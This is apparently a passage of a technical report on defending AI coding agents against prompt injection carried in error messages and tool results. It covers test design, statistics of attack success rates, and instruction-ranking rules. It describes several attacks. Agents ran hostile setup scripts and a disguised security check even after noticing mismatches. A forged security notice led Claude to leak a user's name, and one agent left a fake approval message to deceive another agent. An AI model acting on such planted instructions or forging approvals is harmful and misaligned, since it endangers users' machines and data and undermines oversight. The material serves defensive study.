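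The experiment doesn't show how much each explanation contributes. Measuring that would take one run with the safeguards on and the spare search command removed, and another with the safeguards off and the command available. A third possibility is that the models refused, as they often had without a harness. When called directly, GPT-5.5 had refused the first error version and 77% of all versions. The product test did not include the two most compliant models, GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-Coder.

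Bagmar and Saraf isolated the harness's effect more cleanly by running the same model on an identical repository in two products. The hostile text was in the project's documentation, which directed the agent to an untrusted source of packages. Claude Opus 4.8 caught the problem in 10 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. With a different address for the untrusted source, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the reverse pattern, catching it in 0 of 10 runs in Claude Code and 10 of 10 in Copilot CLI. A team therefore needs to test both the bare model and the product, because neither result can be inferred from the other, and to repeat both tests when the model or the product changes.

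### Designing a fairer test

A sound test begins from a saved state. Xu and Wu replayed each task up to a chosen tool call, saved the environment, and continued from that point with different error texts, so that only the text differed between runs. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a workbench that runs a similar test on agents connected through MCP. It sits between the agent and its tools and replaces a tool's real response with one of twelve faults, which cover failed calls, bad data and security attacks. Its five test configurations passed most of the security cases but only about half of the bad-data cases, which is a reason to include mundane faults.

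For each scenario, the team needs four versions of the tool result:

| Tool result | Without the planted instruction | With the planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Successful | How often the agent completes the task when nothing is wrong | How often it obeys text in ordinary data |
| Error | How often it recovers from a harmless failure | How often it obeys the same text in an error |

The right-hand column shows whether the agent obeys the instruction, and the left-hand column shows how much work it completes without an attack. The team should count completed tasks in all four cells. Without the harmless error for comparison, the team can't tell whether an agent stopped because of the instruction or because its tool had failed.

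Errors and successes are difficult to match, because a successful search normally returns results and a failed one does not. One remedy is to compare the failed search with a successful search that found nothing, so that the agent has equally little to work with in both cases. The planted instruction should be worded identically in both. It also helps to vary the error flag and the error's wording separately, because a forged message inside a web page has the wording without the flag. A team that always changes both together will learn little about forgeries.

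The instruction in the error should call for something the agent would otherwise have no reason to do, and the test must run in an isolated copy without real credentials. A mock email tool that records messages without sending them works well. A pointless action, such as writing a word to a log, is even safer but less informative, because a model that follows a harmless instruction may still refuse to send out a customer list.

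The wording should vary equally across both kinds of result. If a team writes ten phrasings, it should finalize them before the first run, put each one into both kinds of result, and report the averages. If it wants to know the worst case, it can search for the most effective message, with the same number of tries for each kind of result. It should then measure the winning messages again on scenarios not used in the search, because a message chosen from many candidates usually scored well partly by luck.

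#### Runs and scenarios

Models do not give the same answer every time, so one run per message is too few. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time. Even ten runs leave a wide margin of error. Bagmar and Saraf calculate that 6 catches in 10 runs are compatible with a true catch rate between 31% and 83%.

Adding scenarios usually helps more than adding runs, because ten runs of one scenario mostly show how the agent handles that scenario. Xu and Wu used 24 scenarios for each type of failure and three runs of each text, and they based their margins of error on the scenarios. By a standard calculation, a team needs about 30 independent scenarios on each side to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 17% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 80 for a difference between 20% and 40%. Using the same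 scenarios on both sides, as in the table, normally lowers these numbers.

#### Delivery and scoring

Before counting a refusal, the team should check that the message reached the model. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) planted instructions at different points in a chain of tool calls. In five combinations of scenario and position, the agent never reached the planted text, so the lack of successful attacks there doesn't show that it resisted them. The Codex runs in which the import error never appeared don't show resistance either. Searching the recorded context for the planted text is enough to find such cases.

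Scoring can also overcount successful attacks. The same study's scoring program counted a success whenever the attacker's target appeared anywhere in the record and the agent used any action tool, even for an unrelated purpose. An agent that quoted the target in a warning and then did its normal work could count as compromised. A reliable score compares the tool call and its arguments with the planted instruction. In the June study, more than 80% of the replies contained tool calls that could be scored this way, and a language model judged the rest.

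Test results should record whether the agent warned the user separately from whether it obeyed the instruction. GPT-5.5 sometimes flagged an instruction but still complied with it, and Bagmar and Saraf saw agents install a package and then raise the alarm. They count this as a failure because the installation may already have run the attacker's code. Unlike silent compliance, though, it gives the user a chance to react.

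#### Harmless errors

Some of the errors in the test should contain correct and necessary advice, and the agent should lose points for not taking it. Otherwise, an agent could score well by ignoring every error. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) shows why a test should include both good and bad advice. The study tried three prompts that encouraged six models to question what their tools returned. On average, all three reduced reliance on wrong results, but one also made the agents less accurate when the tool was right.

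A team that works with coding agents can start with *CodeIPI*, a public test from the UK's AI Security Institute. It contains 35 samples with a planted instruction and 10 harmless ones, and it runs in a container without outgoing connections, with dummy secrets for the agent to leak. It also records how often the agent flags the instruction. The April 2026 results include no false positives, but ten harmless samples are too few to rule out a substantial false positive rate. The team would still have to add errors from its own inventory, and it will probably learn more from those.

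Testers should run the whole set at least twice, once with the model in a plain loop that has the same tools and standing instructions as the product, and once in the full product. If the product does better, switching off one safeguard at a time will show which is responsible. Removing any tool that lets the agent work around the failure is also worthwhile, since not every customer's installation will have it.

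### Zero successes in 720 attempts

When no attack in a test succeeds, it can be unclear how much the result proves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the best-known example, an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In auto mode, a guard classifier reviews the agent's tool calls so that the user does not have to approve each one. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

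If none of *n* attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 720 attempts, it is 0.42%. This assumes that each attempt succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes is then (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the bound is the value of *p* at which this chance is 5%.

But ten runs of one scenario are unlikely to be independent, because the attack is the same each time and a model that detects it once will probably detect it again. In the extreme case, nine of the ten runs add no information, and the evaluation has only 72 independent observations. The upper bound is then 4.1%, about ten times as high.

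The right bound is probably between these two. A common approximation divides the number of attempts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With ten runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.5, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 131 independent ones, and the bound is 2.3%. The evaluation's results can't be used to estimate ρ, because they were all the same.

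Figures for an older model suggest that the correlation between attempts can be considerable. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments, where an automated attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% with ten and 99% with a hundred. The shortfall at a hundred suggests that some targets resisted repeated attempts while others failed early. The attacker adapted its messages, so these were not exact repeats. A cautious estimate would therefore be closer to 4% than to 0.4%.

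The same formula applies to smaller tests:

| Independent observations without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 72 | 4.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 720 | 0.42% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

The first row applies to the ten harmless samples in UK AISI's test if repeating a sample adds little information. The formula would give 3.3% for the 90 runs with the misleading import error. But all 90 used the same project and error, so they are strong evidence about that error and only weak evidence about errors in general.

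Even a low bound on an attack's success rate may be too high for an agent that strangers can approach as often as they like. If each attempt has an independent 0.4% chance of working, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts works is about 33%.

#### What the zero measures

The other results from Trajectory Labs help separate the model's effect from the harness's. Anthropic reports an average attack success rate of 0.09% for its latest models with permission checks bypassed. If that average covers the same three models, it corresponds to 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. There were none with auto mode, but a difference of two could easily be chance. The zero therefore mostly reflects the models, and is weak evidence of how much protection auto mode adds.

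The harness setting clearly affected the success rate for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a mode in which Codex checks actions automatically. These percentages match 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts each. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results came out, so the lower figure may be out of date.

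Trajectory Labs connected both products to a browser through its own software, so the results do not reflect the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions. Anthropic advises reading the results as a measurement of the underlying model. It does not say how many of the 72 scenarios involved an error, a refusal or a warning. That number matters more than the total for anyone concerned with feedback messages. If there were only six such scenarios and no attack succeeded in them, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be 39%.

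Bounds calculated this way, including the 0.4% and 4%, apply only to further scenarios of the same sort as the 72 in the set, and an attacker can devise other kinds. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, an attack from outside the set worked on Opus 5 in auto mode in three of five runs, a small sample. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement published before that attack became public, Willison (2026) asked for more independent confirmation.

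### Attackers who adjust their messages

Trajectory Labs took attacks optimised against Claude Opus 4.7 and ran them unchanged on the newer models. This is a reasonable choice for a fixed set of attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in their competition, worked on each of the other models 44% to 81% of the time. But none of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A team that borrows its test messages from experiments on weak models may therefore see every attack fail even though its agent is vulnerable to stronger ones.

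A real attacker can study the defence and revise the message after each failure. Narisetty and colleagues cite twelve published defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero on fixed sets of attacks. When researchers designed attacks for each defence, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

Progent, a system that checks each tool call against fixed rules outside the model, held up better in an adaptive test by Narisetty and colleagues. It cut the average success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with knowledge of the rules succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues used one small model and one handwritten attack template, and they describe the result only as consistent with the idea that fixed rules are harder to get around than detectors.

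For feedback messages, an adaptive tester should have the inventory, the source code of the error templates and a description of every safeguard, including which fields the harness replaces with placeholders. The tester should also be able to see how the agent responds and try again. Testers should agree on the number of attempts beforehand and report the success rate after one, ten and a hundred, because a single percentage would have hidden the difference between 4.7% and 63.0% for Opus 4.5. The fixed set remains useful as a quick check after each update to the model or harness, and any message that succeeds in the adaptive test can be added to it.

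## Deciding whether to carry out a suggested fix

An agent has to act on some of the advice in its error messages, so the team needs a way to decide which.

It helps to separate the message's diagnosis, which reports what went wrong (such as "the settings file is missing"), from its suggested fix, which is the step to take (such as "run the setup program"). They need separate decisions because a true diagnosis can come with a harmful fix.

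### A true diagnosis with a harmful fix

An agent can often check a diagnosis because it describes the present state of a system. If the diagnosis is that a settings file is missing, for example, the agent can look for the file. But confirming the diagnosis does not make the suggested fix safe. Several steps might create the missing file, and one of them might also copy the user's passwords.

In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI security, describe such a case. In their June demonstration, a developer asked Claude Code to get a public project running. Claude Code installed the requirements, tried to use the program and got an error. The program did need a setup step first, as the error message stated. The message also named the step, and Claude Code ran it. That step started a script that fetched text from a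 source the attacker controlled and ran it as a command. The attacker could then use the machine with the developer's privileges, while the terminal showed two ordinary lines about setup.

Hall and Engelbrecht did not publish a success rate or the number of runs, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work, but not how often. It also can't show whether the error caused Claude Code to take the suggested step, because the project's setup notes called for the same step and Claude Code might have followed them even without the error.

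The notes may help explain why Claude Code detected no problem. In Bagmar and Saraf's experiment, the agents that rejected a misleading error had project files that contradicted it. In the 0DIN project, the files were consistent with the error because the same person had written both.

Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner or human reviewer would have caught the attack. They are right about the final command, which was never in the project, but the script contained a line that ran whatever it fetched, and a reviewer looking for such lines could have found it. They propose that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it starts and anything those scripts fetch. Because the attacker can change the fetched text at any time, a preview only helps if the harness runs the same copy it displayed.

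Separating the diagnosis from the suggested fix also helps with harmless errors. In Xu and Wu's tests with expired logins, an agent could have kept the diagnosis, rejected the impossible repair step and looked for another fix.

A message's diagnosis and its suggested fix call for different defences. Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence*, distinguish false claims, which can mislead any reader, from embedded instructions, which only a model would follow. They point out that current injection defences look for instructions, so they miss false claims that contain none. Checking a diagnosis requires evidence from another source, while guarding against a harmful fix requires limits on what the agent may do.

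### Linter messages written for agents

The 0DIN error resembles a legitimate practice, the linter messages with repair instructions that Lopopolo's team at OpenAI writes for its agents.

The team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file. According to Lopopolo, the file crowded out the task and soon went out of date. The engineers replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to other documents, and they enforce many rules through linters and tests. A linter message takes up space in the context only when the code breaks a rule. A rule also applies to the whole codebase, and the engineers can turn a recurring review comment into a rule instead of repeating it. The agent can run the linter again to check whether the repair worked. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* adds that agents with rules but no feedback never find out whether the rules work. Lopopolo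 does not measure how much the repair instructions contribute on their own.

An attacker who could change these messages could instruct the agent directly. On Lopopolo's team, Codex wrote the linters. Human review is optional, few checks can block a merge, and agents often merge their own work, so one agent can write the advice that later agents receive. If hostile text led an agent to alter a linter message, every later agent that broke the rule would get the altered advice from the team's own tool. Lopopolo reports no such incident, and outsiders have few ways into an internal project, but a public project that accepts changes from strangers is more exposed.

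Many teams also load linter rules as plugins from outside suppliers, who write the fixed wording and can change it in an update without anyone on the team editing a line. Suppliers are occasionally hostile. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that in May 2026 the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for AI agents to delete jqwik tests and code. Claude Code detected the instruction and stopped, but other agents did not.

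A team should therefore treat a change to a linter's rules, plugins or configuration as a change to the agent's instructions. A person should review each change, and plugins should stay at a fixed version until someone has read the messages in the new one. This is probably little work, since most projects rarely change their linter setup.

The harness can also limit what the agent can do in response to linter advice. Lint fixes, such as splitting a long file or renaming a variable, usually require only edits to the project, so a linter message that advises the agent to install software, contact an address or switch off a check is unusual. A harness that gives the agent only file editing and the linter during lint repairs would block most such steps, whoever wrote the message.

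### Security reviews of hostile code

A security review is harder to restrict, because the user asks the agent to read code that may be hostile. In a demonstration named Friendly Fire, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute added files to a copy of an open-source Python library and asked coding agents to test its security. The library's documentation recommended running a security check, which launched a hostile program.

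Claude Code ran the program in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex ran it in Auto-review with GPT-5.5. Neither product asked the user for approval. The AI Now Institute repeated the attack "numerous times, with success" but does not report a success rate. Sonnet 5 in auto mode was one of the configurations that resisted every attempt in the Trajectory Labs evaluation, but that resistance evidently did not extend to this kind of attack.

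In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the added files did not belong to the original library, and Opus 4.8 saw that the program did not match the source code supplied with it, but both ran the program anyway. A harness could require the agent to stop and report such a mismatch before running anything, though this would work only if the agent noticed the mismatch.

The AI Now Institute advises against letting any agent read untrusted data while it can run arbitrary code. Taken literally, this would rule out much ordinary work, including asking an agent to get a downloaded project running. An agent reviewing code is easier to restrict, since it can read and search files without a terminal. If the review needs tests, the team can run them in an isolated container without credentials. The institute objects that such containers have flaws and cites two published vulnerabilities in Claude Code's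 containers. Those flaws are a good reason to keep secrets out of the container, but a container is still worth using.

#### Comments claiming that the code is safe

A review agent without a terminal can't launch a hostile program, but it can still miss a flaw. *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* (Thornton, 2026) tested whether planted comments make this more likely. Eight models reviewed 100 short programs, each with one known flaw, once without comments and once with comments claiming that someone had already audited and approved the code.

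The comments made no statistically significant difference for any model. Claude Opus 4.6 found 95% of the flaws without the comments and 94% with them. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the weakest of the eight, went from 53% to 58%. More elaborate comments, with invented reviewers or references to real security standards, worked no better on a subset of 30 programs.

This is reassuring, but each model reviewed each version only once, so the results for the weaker models are noisy. With Llama 3.3, for example, the comments coincided with 12 new misses and 11 new catches. The net difference is one percentage point, with a 95% margin of error of about nine points.

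The scoring may also hide some of the effect. A program counted a flaw as found if the model's answer contained a certain keyword, and some comments contained that keyword too. A model that repeated a comment's denial of the flaw could therefore be counted as having found it. Thornton checked 14 answers to the elaborate comments by hand and found one such case, so the problem is probably small.

#### Why other studies found larger effects

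Thornton's result applies only to fixed comments, because Thornton wrote them in advance and did not adjust them to the models' answers. In *ALIBI*, Wu and Nita-Rotaru (2026) tested both fixed and tailored comments on four vulnerability detectors. A fixed reassuring comment overturned 3% to 17% of correct verdicts, while tailored comments overturned more than 90%.

Where the claim appears also seems to matter. In *Measuring and Exploiting Confirmation Bias in LLM-Assisted Security Code Review* (Mitropoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026), four older models' detection rates fell by 16 to 93 percentage points when the review request itself described the code as free of bugs. The researchers also wrote misleading descriptions for pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that reintroduced known flaws. These succeeded in 35% of 34 cases against GitHub Copilot with a single attempt, and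 in 88% of 17 cases against Claude Code when the attacker could revise the text, though both samples were small.

A model has some reason to give a statement in the request more weight than a comment in the code, since the request normally comes from its user. Another possible explanation is that the model can compare a comment with the code but can't check a claim about an earlier review. This can't be the whole explanation, because some of Thornton's comments also described protections outside the code.

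The amount of code may matter too. Thornton's programs were typically 15 to 60 lines long. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) found that AI models detected only 12% to 18% of malicious files larger than 3 MB, regardless of the comments.

Thornton's models also only had to give a verdict, while the agents in the AI Now demonstration could act. A model that judges short programs well may still run a dangerous one, as Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did after detecting a mismatch. Thornton's result is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent will carry out a suggested fix.

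#### Passing scanner results to a review agent

Review agents often receive the results of an earlier scan, and these can change the verdict. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) told eight models that an automated analysis had marked code as safe or vulnerable, which shifted their verdicts by an average of 23.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 28 percentage points more of the flawed C and C++ samples when told that the scan had marked them vulnerable. However, its false alarms on sound code rose by 32 points, so it was flagging more code overall without getting better at recognising flaws.

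Specific findings are more useful than a general verdict. Thornton gave four models the findings of a static analyser, a program that searches code for known patterns of error, and asked them to verify each one. The models detected 96.9% of the flaws this way, compared with 92% to 94% when they had only the code with its misleading comments. The test favoured this method because Thornton had chosen only flaws that a static analyser could find and did not count false alarms.

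A harness can pass on each finding with its line number and ask the agent to verify it, but leave out a bare all-clear, which gives the agent nothing to check. It should also leave out the author's description of the change. Mitropoulos and colleagues removed such descriptions and added explicit instructions, which restored detection in all the Copilot cases and 94% of the Claude Code cases. Removing code comments is less advisable. In Thornton's test, it lowered DeepSeek Chat's detection rate from 93% to 89%, possibly because useful comments were removed too.

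### Five questions to ask in order

The cases above suggest a sequence of questions that can serve as a working procedure. Nobody seems to have tested the sequence as a whole, so it is unproven as a defence.

1. Is the step within the user's request? A user who asks for a working project has not asked the agent to delete tests or weaken a security setting. This question rules out less when the request is broad, since "security testing" can cover running almost anything.
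2. Can the agent confirm the diagnosis from another source? The source should have a different author, because two files by the same person count as one. For a report from Sentry, where strangers can file errors, reproducing the crash is better confirmation than finding a second report. If the diagnosis fails this check, the agent should drop the suggested fix too.
3. What would the step run or fetch? The agent or harness follows the command to the scripts it starts and the files they download. If someone outside can change any of this after the check, the answer is "unknown" and the step should not run.
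4. Can the user undo it? Version control can reverse an edit to a file. It can't recall an email, and a stolen key remains usable until somebody replaces it.
5. Who must approve it? A reversible edit inside the project may need no approval. A new outside package should go to the person responsible for the project, and a change to a shared system to whoever runs that system. (How reliably people judge such requests is a matter for the section on calling in a human.)

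Asking the questions in this order saves effort, because the first two can usually be answered with little more than reading or a harmless test. It also improves the approval request, because a person asked to approve a setup command before anyone has answered the third question has little to go on except that the command looks plausible.

| Suggested step | Within the request? | Diagnosis confirmed? | What would it run or fetch? | Decision |
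|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split an overlong file (linter) | Yes | Yes, by counting the lines | Nothing, it only edits project files | Go ahead |
| Run the setup step (0DIN) | Yes | Yes, setup had not run | A script that runs text from outside | Stop |
| Run the security check (AI Now) | Arguably | There was no diagnosis | A program of unknown origin | Stop |
| Delete the tests (jqwik) | No | Not needed | Not needed | Stop |

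Both demonstrations that led agents to run hostile code could pass the first two questions, so the third needs the most care. The harness can also help most with the third question, because ordinary code can block downloads from unlisted addresses even if hostile text in the context has influenced the model's judgement of what the user wanted.

### An ordinary missing-dependency error

Suppose a user asks an agent to get an old reporting script in the company's repository running again. The script stops because Python can't find a module named `yaml`. The script catches the error and adds a line advising the reader to install a package that the agent doesn't recognise. The error comes from Python, but the suggested fix comes from whoever wrote that line.

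The request covers installing a library that the script needs, in the script's own environment. It does not cover changing the Python installation that other programs on the machine use, adding a new package source, or running the installer as an administrator.

To confirm the diagnosis, the agent checks that the script uses `yaml` and tries to load the module separately. It also checks that it is using the right environment, since the library may be installed in another. Here the module is missing, so the diagnosis is correct.

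The package name needs a separate check, because a module and the package that supplies it can have different names. The `yaml` module, for example, normally comes from a package named PyYAML. The repository has a lock file, committed by a colleague last year, which lists the exact version and checksum of every package the project uses. It includes PyYAML but not the package named in the error. The agent therefore accepts the diagnosis but installs PyYAML instead of the suggested package. If the whole project had come from a stranger, the lock file would be no better evidence than the error, and the agent could consult PyYAML's own documentation or a company list of approved packages.

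Installing PyYAML downloads the package and its dependencies, and some packages run code during installation. The agent can first use the package manager to list what it would install. It should then install the version listed in the lock file, using the company's usual source, and have the package manager verify the checksum. A prebuilt package avoids running build code on the user's machine, although the library's code will still run when the script loads it.

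Deleting the environment removes the installed files but does not reverse anything the library's code has already done. This risk is small for a known version of a familiar library. The agent should first install and run an unfamiliar package in a container without company credentials.

Since the lock file already lists this version of PyYAML, a harness rule can allow the installation without anyone's approval. If PyYAML were not listed, the agent would be adding a new dependency, and the project's maintainer should decide. The maintainer needs the package's name, version and source, and the reason for installing it.

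The maintainer might prefer to avoid the dependency. Lopopolo describes having Codex write a small helper instead of using a public package, because the behaviour of public libraries was sometimes hard for the agent to understand. If the script reads only three simple settings, a few lines of code may be enough, but writing a full replacement for PyYAML would probably introduce more problems than it avoided.

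The agent should also tell the user that the error recommends a different package from the one in the lock file. The advice may be out of date, or someone may have planted it. Either way, somebody should correct the message, because the next agent to run the script in a fresh environment will get the same advice.

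## Deciding how much authority a message has

An agent reads too many messages to work out from scratch what each suggested step would do. The companies that train models therefore also teach them a ranking of sources, so that a request from the user counts for more than the same words in an error message.

### The published rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out such a ranking for OpenAI's models. The document's own fixed rules come first, followed by system messages (which only OpenAI writes), the developer's messages, the user's messages, and default guidelines that the context can override. Tool results, the model's own earlier messages and quoted text have no authority, even when the quoted text appears in a message from the developer. The model should treat any instruction in them as information.

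An instruction's authority depends on the role of the message that contains it, and the application, not the model, assigns that role. If someone signs a line in an error message with the developer's name, the line still has only the authority of a tool result.

On its own this would be too strict, because people want a coding agent to follow the instruction files in their project. OpenAI therefore lets users delegate authority to tool results, often implicitly. The model should ignore instructions that have nothing to do with the task and follow low-risk ones that the user clearly intended. If the user may have intended an instruction but it could do serious damage, the model should ask. Otherwise it should act on its best guess and state the assumption prominently. Users presumably delegate authority in this way to the repair advice in their team's own linter messages.

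These rules come from the October 2025 edition. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a revision in August 2026, but none of the listed changes concern tool results.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach for Anthropic's models in less formal terms. Claude acts on instructions from Anthropic, the operators who build products on its models, and users. It treats instructions in documents, search results and tool results as information to consider, not as orders. Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and should look harder at requests to loosen its behaviour than at requests to be more careful.

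Both documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match its description. OpenAI has also published 596 test prompts for 225 clauses of the Model Spec. That averages fewer than three prompts per clause, too few to show much about how well models follow any one rule, including the rule on tool results.

### Genuine refusals in an untrusted role

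The rankings don't work well for refusals. A refusal usually arrives in a tool result, so under a strict reading of the rules it has no more authority than a stranger's web page.

The block holds whatever the agent does, but any other instruction in the refusal works only if the agent follows it. Suppose the harness blocks an upload and adds that the agent should not send the file some other way. An agent that treats this sentence only as information may then email the file if no rule covers email. But an agent that obeys such sentences in tool results will also obey them when they come from a web page. The error flag doesn't help much, because MCP treats errors and successful results as text with equal trust, as Patel and Pai point out.

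A developer can avoid part of the problem by saying in the standing instructions that, after a block, the agent should tell the user and not look for another route. The refusal then only has to report the block, and the authority comes from the developer's instructions. The agent still needs to know whether the harness really blocked anything.

### Role confusion

Ranking messages by role works only if models keep track of which role each piece of text has. A model receives its context as one stream of text, with special markers, or tags, showing where each role's text begins and ends.

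Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how role tags affect a model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the tags of five roles: system, user, tool, the model's own reasoning, and its answers. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate a text's role from those activations. Because the passages were identical across roles, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags.

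The researchers next applied such probes to text from 200 real conversations, using four open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. When they put users' messages in tool tags, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. In a separate conversation about gardening, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with either the correct tags or user tags, and 83% with no tags. Style therefore affected the models' internal representation of a text's source far more than the tags did.

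This also affected behaviour. In one experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page containing a hidden instruction to upload a secret file. The instruction alone worked in 0% to 2% of attempts on most models, and in 26% on the smallest open one. When the page also contained text in the style of the model's own reasoning, it worked in 56% to 70%.

The best evidence that style caused the difference comes from a chat version of the experiment with 313 harmful requests. When another model rewrote the fake reasoning to remove its characteristic style but keep its argument, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered, since absurd justifications worked about as often (60%) as plausible ones (63%). A rewrite can change more than style, but the rewritten text also scored as much less like reasoning on the probes.

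Ye and colleagues tested instructions that imitate a user by keeping the command the same and varying the text around it. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the probe gave the command the lowest scores as user text, and 70% of the time when it gave the highest. Plain statements about who had written the command were enough to raise the score. This part of the study is weaker evidence of causation, because the surrounding texts may also have differed in persuasiveness.

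None of these experiments used text styled as an error or a refusal, so they don't show that a forged refusal benefits from the same effect. It may not need to, because a fake error on a web page arrives in a tool result, just as a real error does, and even a model that tracked roles perfectly couldn't tell them apart by role. Role confusion is a greater danger when the forged text imitates the user or the developer, such as a fake note of approval.

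### Failures of ranking, and newer models

Geng, Li and colleagues tested the ranking in *Control Illusion* (2025; published at AAAI 2026) by giving six models conflicting instructions of different rank, including simple conflicts about formatting. Separating the system message from the user's message did not reliably make the models follow the higher-ranking instruction. The models had a strong tendency to follow certain kinds of instruction, whatever their rank. Careful prompting and further training brought modest improvements.

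These failures could come from role confusion, or the model may represent the roles correctly but give them too little weight. Either way, if a model has trouble distinguishing system messages from user messages, a team should not expect it to draw finer distinctions among tool results.

More recent models resist hostile instructions much better. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, trying to extract a secret, and nobody succeeded. The assistant had standing instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, so the result reflects both the model and the prompt. The July 2026 evaluation, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded, also suggests that newer models are more resistant.

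Such results can't show whether the models have become better at tracking roles, because a model can also resist an attack by recognising it. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences mostly rely on recognising known attacks. Such recognition may not protect against malicious feedback messages, because a routine error with a plausible remedy, like the false diagnoses that Pasquini and colleagues planted in logs, resembles few known attacks.

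### A forged security notice

In July 2026 Ayush Paul demonstrated a forged message that worked on Claude's chat assistant. According to Willison, Paul built a website that showed one page only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude. He disguised the page as a notice from a well-known security service, with text saying that Claude was unauthenticated and that AI assistants could authenticate by giving their user's name.

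Claude had access to memories of the user's earlier conversations. It could not send the site a message, but it could open links, and Paul could see which ones it opened. He learned the user's name, home city and employer from those links.

To prevent this kind of leak, Anthropic had limited Claude's web-fetching tool to addresses that the user had entered or a search had returned, with one exception: the tool could also open links on pages it had already fetched. Paul used this exception, and Anthropic has since removed it. The company paid no bounty because, by its account, it had already found the problem internally.

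The fix limited where the tool could go, which protects the user even if Claude gets no better at recognising fake notices and the next one is more convincing. In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb objects that Anthropic closed one channel and left the underlying condition in place. The criticism is fair, because any request to a stranger's server gives the stranger some information, even if the tool is officially read-only.

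A technical check on the notice's origin could easily have misled the agent, because Paul controlled the server and could also have sent a real access-denied status code. That code would have shown only that the website's owner wanted Claude to authenticate. Even a genuine notice from a security service would have had no authority over the user's personal details.

### More cautious, but never less

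An agent often can't find out who wrote a message, so a team may want a rule for uncertain cases. A natural one is that an unverified message may make the agent more cautious but never less. Claude's constitution includes a milder version of this rule, an instruction to look harder at requests that loosen behaviour.

The rule works well against forged permission. During a security test in July 2026, an AI agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. As Willison recounts from the institute's report, it also left a fake bot message for the next AI agent, stating that the change was approved and waiting to be merged. An agent following the rule would disregard the message and look up the approval in the project's own records. If the approval were real, the agent would lose only the time for one extra call. The same applies to a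 comment that a scan found nothing, or an email that a restriction no longer applies.

Forged caution can stop the agent's work (see the section on limiting retries). The rule also fails when an attacker presents a harmful step as a safety measure. Paul's notice did this by describing the disclosure of the user's name as authentication. In a similar invented case in the Model Spec, a user asks the model to follow the IT department's new security procedures on an internal wiki. Someone has tampered with the page, adding steps to switch off two-factor authentication and give outside accounts administrator access. OpenAI wants the model to stop and ask, even though the user told it to follow the page.

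A more precise version of the rule depends on the action, not on how the message describes it. An unverified message may remove a step from the agent's plan or add a check that sends nothing out, but it may not add any other step. To apply this, the agent can ask whether it would still take the step if the message had only reported a failure and given no advice. In that case, Claude would have had no reason to open Paul's links.

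The tighter wording also excludes a lot of good advice, such as an instruction in an error message to log in again with a tool the agent has. It therefore suits web pages and emails better than the team's own tools. If the inventory shows that no outsider can write any part of a tool's advice, the agent can follow that advice within the limits of the user's request.

Neither wording covers cases where doing less causes harm. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger published an attack on Claude Code's auto mode. Willison reports that in a few runs, Claude noticed that hostile software was running and tried to stop it, but the guard classifier blocked the command. The refusal was genuine and looked cautious, but it left the software running. A forged message could do similar harm by persuading an agent to stop halfway through moving a database. OpenAI advises that before starting an irreversible action,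 a model should prepare for a sudden shutdown, for instance by making a backup. An agent that has done so can heed a doubtful warning with less risk.

### Proofs of origin

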